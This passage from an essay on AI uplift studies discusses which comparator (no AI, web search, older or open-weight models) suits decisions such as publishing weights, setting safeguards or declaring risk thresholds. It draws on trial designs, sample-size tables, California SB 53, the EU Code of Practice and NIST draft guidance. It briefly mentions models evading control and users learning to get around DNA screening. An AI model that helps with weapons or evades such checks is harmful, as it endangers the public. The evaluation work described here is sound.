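|---|---|
| No AI, with blocking and checks on compliance | AI against no AI, for people of today |
| Whatever tools participants normally use | The new model against current practice |
| One fixed older model | The new model against that older model |
| "The internet", without checks | A mixture that depends on how many controls use AI |

Amazon's three-group design measures only the effect of having AI compared with having none, since its groups differ in when they get the model and none has an older one. A trial that gave one group no AI, another an existing model and a third the new model would also measure how much the new model adds over the existing one, and would need 50% more people than a two-group trial. Policies make it easier to confuse these two effects. According to the 2026 guidelines, many capability thresholds refer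 to increases in human ability without saying whether the people in the baseline have AI.

The effect of having a better model can differ greatly from the effect of having any AI. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut developers off from Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of them went back to the older Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used this interruption as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, losing Fable 5 barely changed how much of the developers' code their projects accepted, while adopting any coding agent had raised it far more. The study is observational, and developers who choose to adopt an agent may differ from those who don't. The amount of accepted code also depends on how quickly other people review it, which a better model cannot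 change much in two weeks.

### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial in which both groups used AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

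This design removes the worst problems of METR's developer experiment. People who refuse to give up AI can take part, and because METR chooses the tasks, participants cannot withhold the ones that AI would speed up most. Measuring the limit in active human time should also make it easier to count the time spent on a task when someone does other work while an agent runs.

The 1.8 is a ratio of times, so it can make a small difference in results look large. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group improved its script only slightly after the middle of the day. The Fable 5 group would then have needed only a slightly better script than the Opus 4.6 group had at 4.4 hours to produce the same ratio. A ratio of times also doesn't measure whether a model lets people do something they otherwise couldn't, which is usually the more important question about weapons.

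Optimising a script suits an AI model well, because the model can run the script, time it and try again. A 1.8-fold speed-up on that task is compatible with Hua's finding of almost no change in accepted code, because much of the work behind accepted code is choosing what to do and persuading others to accept it. The studies also compared against different models, since Hua's developers went back to Opus 4.8 and METR's control arm had Opus 4.6. METR describes its work as a pilot and published it in a series of notes that get less review than its full research posts. One task is enough to show that the method works, but not to estimate how much Fable 5 speeds up AI research in general.

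### An older model as a permanent reference

METR's control arm had a model that was one in a long series. If each study compares only the newest model with the one before it, the studies can miss risk creep. Researchers could avoid this by using the same older model in the control arm of every later trial. The reference would then stay fixed, as a pre-AI baseline does, but control participants would still have AI.

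The reference model would have to remain available for years. The Center for Global Development points out that a randomised trial can take two years or longer, and by then the model it tested may no longer exist. An open-weight model is safer because researchers can keep their own copy. They would also have to preserve the software around it, since better tools can make the same model more useful. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a 2023 baseline, so a control arm with a leading model from that year would fit it better than one with no AI.

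Controls could still cheat by using a newer model, and the formula for contamination would apply to them too. But they would have less reason to cheat than people with no AI.

The main drawback is the number of people the study needs. In the invented example, the first model in the line raised novices' success to 6%. The table gives the number of people each arm would need for an 80% chance of detecting the new model's advantage at the 5% significance level.

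| Control arm | Success in the control arm | New model's advantage | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, rules kept | 4% | 6 points | 280 |
| Web search, but 30% use the open-weight model | 5.5% | 4.5 points | 551 |
| First model in the line, kept as a reference | 6% | 4 points | 719 |
| Existing open-weight model | 9% | 1 point | About 13,500 |

A trial with no AI in the control arm can therefore need fewer participants than one that gives controls an older model, even when nearly a third of the controls break the rules and use AI. Keeping an early model as the reference requires far fewer participants than comparing with the latest one, and the number falls as new models improve on the early model.

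Comparing a new model with an older one can show how much AI adds in total only if another trial has compared the older model with no AI. Suppose one trial found that the older model doubled novices' success (95% interval 1.2 to 3.3), and a later one found that the new model multiplied it by a further 1.5 (1.0 to 2.25). Together they imply a threefold increase over no AI (about 1.6 to 5.7), provided that both trials used the same task and similar people. Each further comparison would widen the interval. Researchers who want to keep no AI as their baseline should therefore run a large trial of the older model against a control group without AI soon, while they can still recruit people willing to join that group.

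## Which comparison serves which decision

A trial can show how much AI adds to web search, or how much a new model adds to an older one. People who disagree about which figure matters often have different decisions in mind. A company deciding whether to publish a model wants to know what publication would change. A government deciding whether to fund better screening of DNA orders wants to know how many attacks the screening would stop, whichever chatbot the attackers used. The same trial could serve both, but they would need different numbers from it.

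For most decisions, the options determine the comparator. The decision-maker works out what people could do under each option and takes the difference. A capability threshold is different because declaring that a model has crossed it doesn't by itself change what anyone can do.

### Five decisions

When a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, it should compare the model with whichever open-weight model from another developer is most helpful for the task in question. Attackers would have that other model even if the company published nothing. Researchers should test both models with their refusals removed. They should base the comparison on the planned release date and forecast when an equal open-weight model would otherwise arrive. The most tempting mistake is to include closed rivals, whose owners can still filter their answers or withdraw them. Because publication is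 permanent, the company should also report how much more its model helps than web search does, to guard against risk creep.

A company that sets safeguards on a hosted model is choosing between the same model with and without filters. For misuse, the right comparator is the mix of open-weight models and web search that refused users would turn to. The company has to estimate this mix, and it should not assume that every refused user switches to another model. Because it can change the filters at any time, it can compare against today's alternatives and repeat the comparison whenever a strong open-weight model comes out. For accidents, the comparator is the company's own model with the filters on, because the people harmed were not looking for the model with the weakest safeguards.

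A declaration that a model has crossed a threshold is a warning, and it has to mean the same thing from year to year. The comparator should therefore keep the same task, kind of participants and tools, such as the internet of a stated year without AI. If the comparator were the best open-weight model, an ability that counted as dangerous in January could stop counting in June because another developer had released a model with the same ability. For a threshold about replacing specialists, the comparator should be specialists working without AI. A company that can do little about the danger can say so when it chooses safeguards. The main worry is that a company will change the stated year, or drop it, as its models approach the threshold.

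General defences work against attackers whatever tools they used. A DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order stops a customer who learned from a textbook as well as one who learned from a chatbot. A government deciding whether to fund such screening, or the repair of software flaws, should compare total risk with and without the defence. The estimate has to cover the years in which the defence will operate, so it must allow for models that don't exist yet. If the government sets its budget by the marginal risk of the latest release, it will probably spend too little, because each release may add almost nothing to a total that is already high.

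An organisation considering whether to replace a human process with AI should compare the AI with that process as it runs now, on the same cases, including its usual mistakes. If the staff already consult a chatbot, the comparison should include their use of it. When the current process is poor, Europe's GAMAB rule for transport sets a stricter test, because it refers to the state of the art. The organisation should use the current process to find out what the change would do, and the best available process to set a minimum standard. It should not compare the AI only with a panel of leading experts it would never hire.

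| Decision | Comparator | Date | Main way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | The most helpful open-weight model, with web search as a check | Day of release, plus a forecast of the next equal model | Counting a closed or merely expected model as available |
| Setting safeguards on a hosted model | Whatever refused users would turn to | Today, repeated after major open-weight releases | Assuming that all of them switch to another model |
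| Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold | Tools without AI, or specialists without AI | A stated year that does not change | Moving or dropping the date |
| Funding general defences | Total harm without the defence | The years in which the defence will operate | Using one release's marginal risk |
| Replacing a human process | The current process on the same cases, with the best available process as a minimum | Just before the change | Comparing with people who would never do the work |

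### The same numbers, two decisions

In the invented example, 4% of novices succeed with web search, 9% with the existing open-weight model and 10% with the new one. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt the task each year.

The developer of the new model is deciding whether to publish its weights. It has agreed in advance to withhold them if publication would add 100 or more successes a year. 90 novices succeed with the open-weight model, and 100 succeed with the new one. Publication would add ten successes, so the developer publishes the weights.

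A government is deciding whether to pay for DNA screening that would stop half of the novices who would otherwise succeed. It considers the screening worth the money if it prevents at least 40 successes a year. The screening would prevent 50 if the developer publishes and 45 if it doesn't, so the government pays either way. Before AI could help novices, the same screening would have prevented only 20, and the government would have turned it down.

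The developer is right that its release changes little, and the government is right that AI has made screening worth buying. Screening is justified even though this release adds only ten successes, and the total of 100 is not a reason to block the release. The experts' 40% success rate doesn't affect either decision, though it would matter for a threshold about replacing specialists.

The two decisions can still affect each other. With screening in place, publication raises the number of successes from 45 to 50. But if people also learned from the new model how to get round the screening, so that the screening stopped only a quarter of them, 75 would succeed. Publication would then add 30 successes instead of five.

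### What law and guidance ask for

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) includes a comparator in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In such an incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition excludes risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model".

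A weapon recipe in a library book therefore doesn't count against a model that repeats it, but a recipe available only from a rival's chatbot does, because that chatbot runs on a foundation model. For information that a model provides, California's comparator is closer to web search (4%) than to the open-weight model (9%).

The law gives no date for this comparison, so the pool of public sources grows every year, and some now contain text that chatbots wrote. If someone posts a chatbot's instructions on a forum, it is unclear whether the forum or the chatbot is the source. It is also unclear how close "substantially similar" has to be. The facts may be scattered over forty papers, while a model puts them in order and answers follow-up questions, which may account for much of its uplift. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model carries out attacks itself.

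The law gives exact figures for deaths and damage but doesn't define how much a model must contribute for its contribution to be "material". Large developers (with annual revenue above $500 million) set their own thresholds, so one could compare its model with the tools of 2021 and another with its competitors' models. The law does forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may give companies a reason to state the baseline when they claim "no significant uplift". By January 2027 and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but the required review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

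The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a voluntary safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Developers of the most advanced models can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Each developer sets its own risk tiers, decides what level of risk is acceptable and justifies the choice. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The Code suggests studying other models on the market as background, but Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether those models can serve as the baseline for safety measures.

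METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical company, sets its hacking tier by comparison with skilled people. A model reaches the tier when it can carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. METR took this to mean solving, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers, so another company could choose a different baseline.

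The Code does specify a comparison for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. Developers of such models can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Under METR's sample policy, they can also skip the full reassessment that a company's most capable models need every six months. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says they need not publish summaries of their safety reports. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the reference model must already comply with the Code, and the test of similarity relies partly on benchmark scores.

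Comparing a new model with a previously evaluated reference model is a reasonable way to decide how much checking the new one needs, since repeating an expensive evaluation on a near-copy adds little information. But the comparison is a poor basis for judging whether the risk is acceptable, because any mistake about the reference model carries over to the new one.

The Code uses open-weight models as the reference for protection against theft. According to METR, a developer doesn't have to meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. In the invented example, the new model needs protection even though it is only one percentage point better than the open-weight model, but a closed model at 8% wouldn't need it. The reference has no fixed date, so the obligation can end on the day somebody publishes a better open-weight model. METR's wording also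 doesn't specify which capabilities count. Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than on general tests, so a closed model could be weaker overall and still be far more useful to a hacker who stole it.

The Code also requires a changelog describing how and why a developer has updated its framework, which is a stronger duty than Zhu's account suggests. A signatory that changed a baseline written into its framework would have to explain how and why to the EU's AI Office.

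Federal guidance comes closer to a post-AI baseline. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, applies only to marginal risk. It advises developers to measure a new model's risk against the tools attackers already have, "such as existing models or other digital tools". A company could therefore truthfully report that the new model in the invented example adds one point under the federal guidance and six under California's treatment of public information.

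Under the draft, developers should update their estimates as circumstances change, so the baseline changes too. The draft doesn't specify how often to update them. The baseline also depends on the attacker, because a professional laboratory that can already make a known pathogen gains less from a model than a beginner does. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. The draft recommends a margin of safety that is larger for more severe or less certain risks.

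One of the draft's examples shows how easily a comparison between models can go wrong. In it, laboratory studies find that model A provides "sufficient uplift" for making a virus, and a developer might then conclude that model B poses a manageable risk because it does much worse than A on questions about laboratory problems. That doesn't follow, because B could be weaker than A and still be dangerous. The argument works only if the studies found A's uplift to be insufficient, so "sufficient" is probably a drafting error.

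### How a comparison becomes useless

A comparison can fail a decision-maker in several ways:

- *It has no comparator.* In the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, every group had chatbots.
- *Nobody states the comparator.* Anthropic's current threshold for known chemical and biological weapons has no stated baseline.
- *The comparator is out of date.* An internet-only control group no longer represents the most easily accessible alternative, as Anthropic described it in 2025.
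- *It fits a different decision.* OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model, couldn't show what publishing gpt-oss would add.
- *Nobody says how large a difference would matter.* OpenAI's policy allows it to lower safeguards if this causes no "meaningful" increase in risk, and Anthropic's 2025 policy relied on a "small" one, but neither company defined its term.

Failing to say in advance how large a difference would matter is the hardest of these faults to fix later, because a company that already knows the result can call almost any difference small. Anthropic avoided this in its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 by setting a numerical limit, so outsiders could judge its response to the result.

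### Designing a study for one decision

The developer in the invented example, which has to decide whether to publish its weights, could plan a trial in six steps.

1. *Name the decision.* The developer writes down who will decide, by what date and between which options. Here the board chooses between publishing the weights and keeping the model on the company's servers.
2. *Choose at least two comparators.* One group gets web search only, a second also gets the best open-weight model, and a third gets web search and the new model. The gap between the second and third groups shows what publication would add, and the gap between the first and third shows the total rise. A fourth group with both models would show whether they help more together.
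3. *Date the comparators.* The developer records the version of each model, the software around it and the period of web access, and keeps a copy of the open-weight model. It also states when the result will expire, for example when a better open-weight model comes out.
4. *Fix the difference that would change the decision.* In established risk-management standards, as Ziosi and colleagues describe them, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses anything. The developer might decide to withhold the weights if the new model raises novices' success by ten percentage points or more over the open-weight model. With 1,000 attempts a year, this is the same limit of 100 extra successes as before.
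5. *Calculate the sample.*
6. *Write down what each result will mean.* If the whole 95% confidence interval lies below ten points, the developer can publish as far as this harm is concerned. If the whole interval lies above ten, it withholds the weights. If the interval includes ten, the developer has not shown that publication is safe, and should extend the trial or wait.

Participants should resemble the attackers the decision is about. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends testing participants' skills at the start instead of relying on what they report, and stopping the groups from sharing information. It also suggests looking closely at the best performers, because a few people may gain a dangerous ability even if the average hardly changes.

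The sample size depends on the success rates that the developer wants to tell apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% significance level, the standard formula is

people per arm = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The open-weight model's rate is 9%, and the developer's limit is ten points higher, at 19%. The sample size per arm is 7.85 × (0.0819 + 0.1539) ÷ 0.01, which rounds up to 186 people, or 558 in a three-arm trial.

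| Smallest difference that would change the decision | Success rates to tell apart | People per arm | Two arms | Three arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% and 14% | 636 | 1,272 | 1,908 |
| 10 points | 9% and 19% | 186 | 372 | 558 |
| 15 points | 9% and 24% | 93 | 186 | 279 |
| 20 points | 9% and 29% | 57 | 114 | 171 |

A trial with 186 people per arm can also provide good evidence that the difference is small. If the new model really adds one point, the trial has about an 84% chance of producing a 95% interval that lies entirely below ten points. The American draft asks for samples big enough to rule out "concerning effect sizes", but leaves developers to decide which sizes are concerning. If the Active Site trial's 153 participants had formed three groups, the trial could have reliably detected only differences of about 21 points or more from a 9% starting rate.

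The third arm adds 186 people. At an assumed $30 an hour, paying them to spend two eight-hour days on a written plan would cost about $89,000. Paying them to attend all 39 four-hour sessions that Active Site offered in its laboratory would cost about $870,000, before materials, space and staff. A company that trains leading models could afford either sum, but most university groups could probably afford only the first.

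A developer that wants to use the same trial for a threshold may need more people. With 186 per arm, it has only about a 63% chance of detecting the new model's six-point advantage over web search. Raising that chance to 80% takes 280 per arm, or 840 in all. If either comparison alone could lead the developer to withhold the model, it also has two chances of a false alarm. Testing each comparison at a stricter 2.5% significance level would raise the original 186 per arm to 225.

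These figures all depend on guessing the open-weight model's success rate correctly, and Active Site's researchers badly overestimated how many novices would finish their tasks. If 30% of novices succeeded with the open-weight model instead of 9%, detecting a ten-point difference would take 354 people per arm. A small pilot would help the developer estimate the success rate before it recruits hundreds of people.
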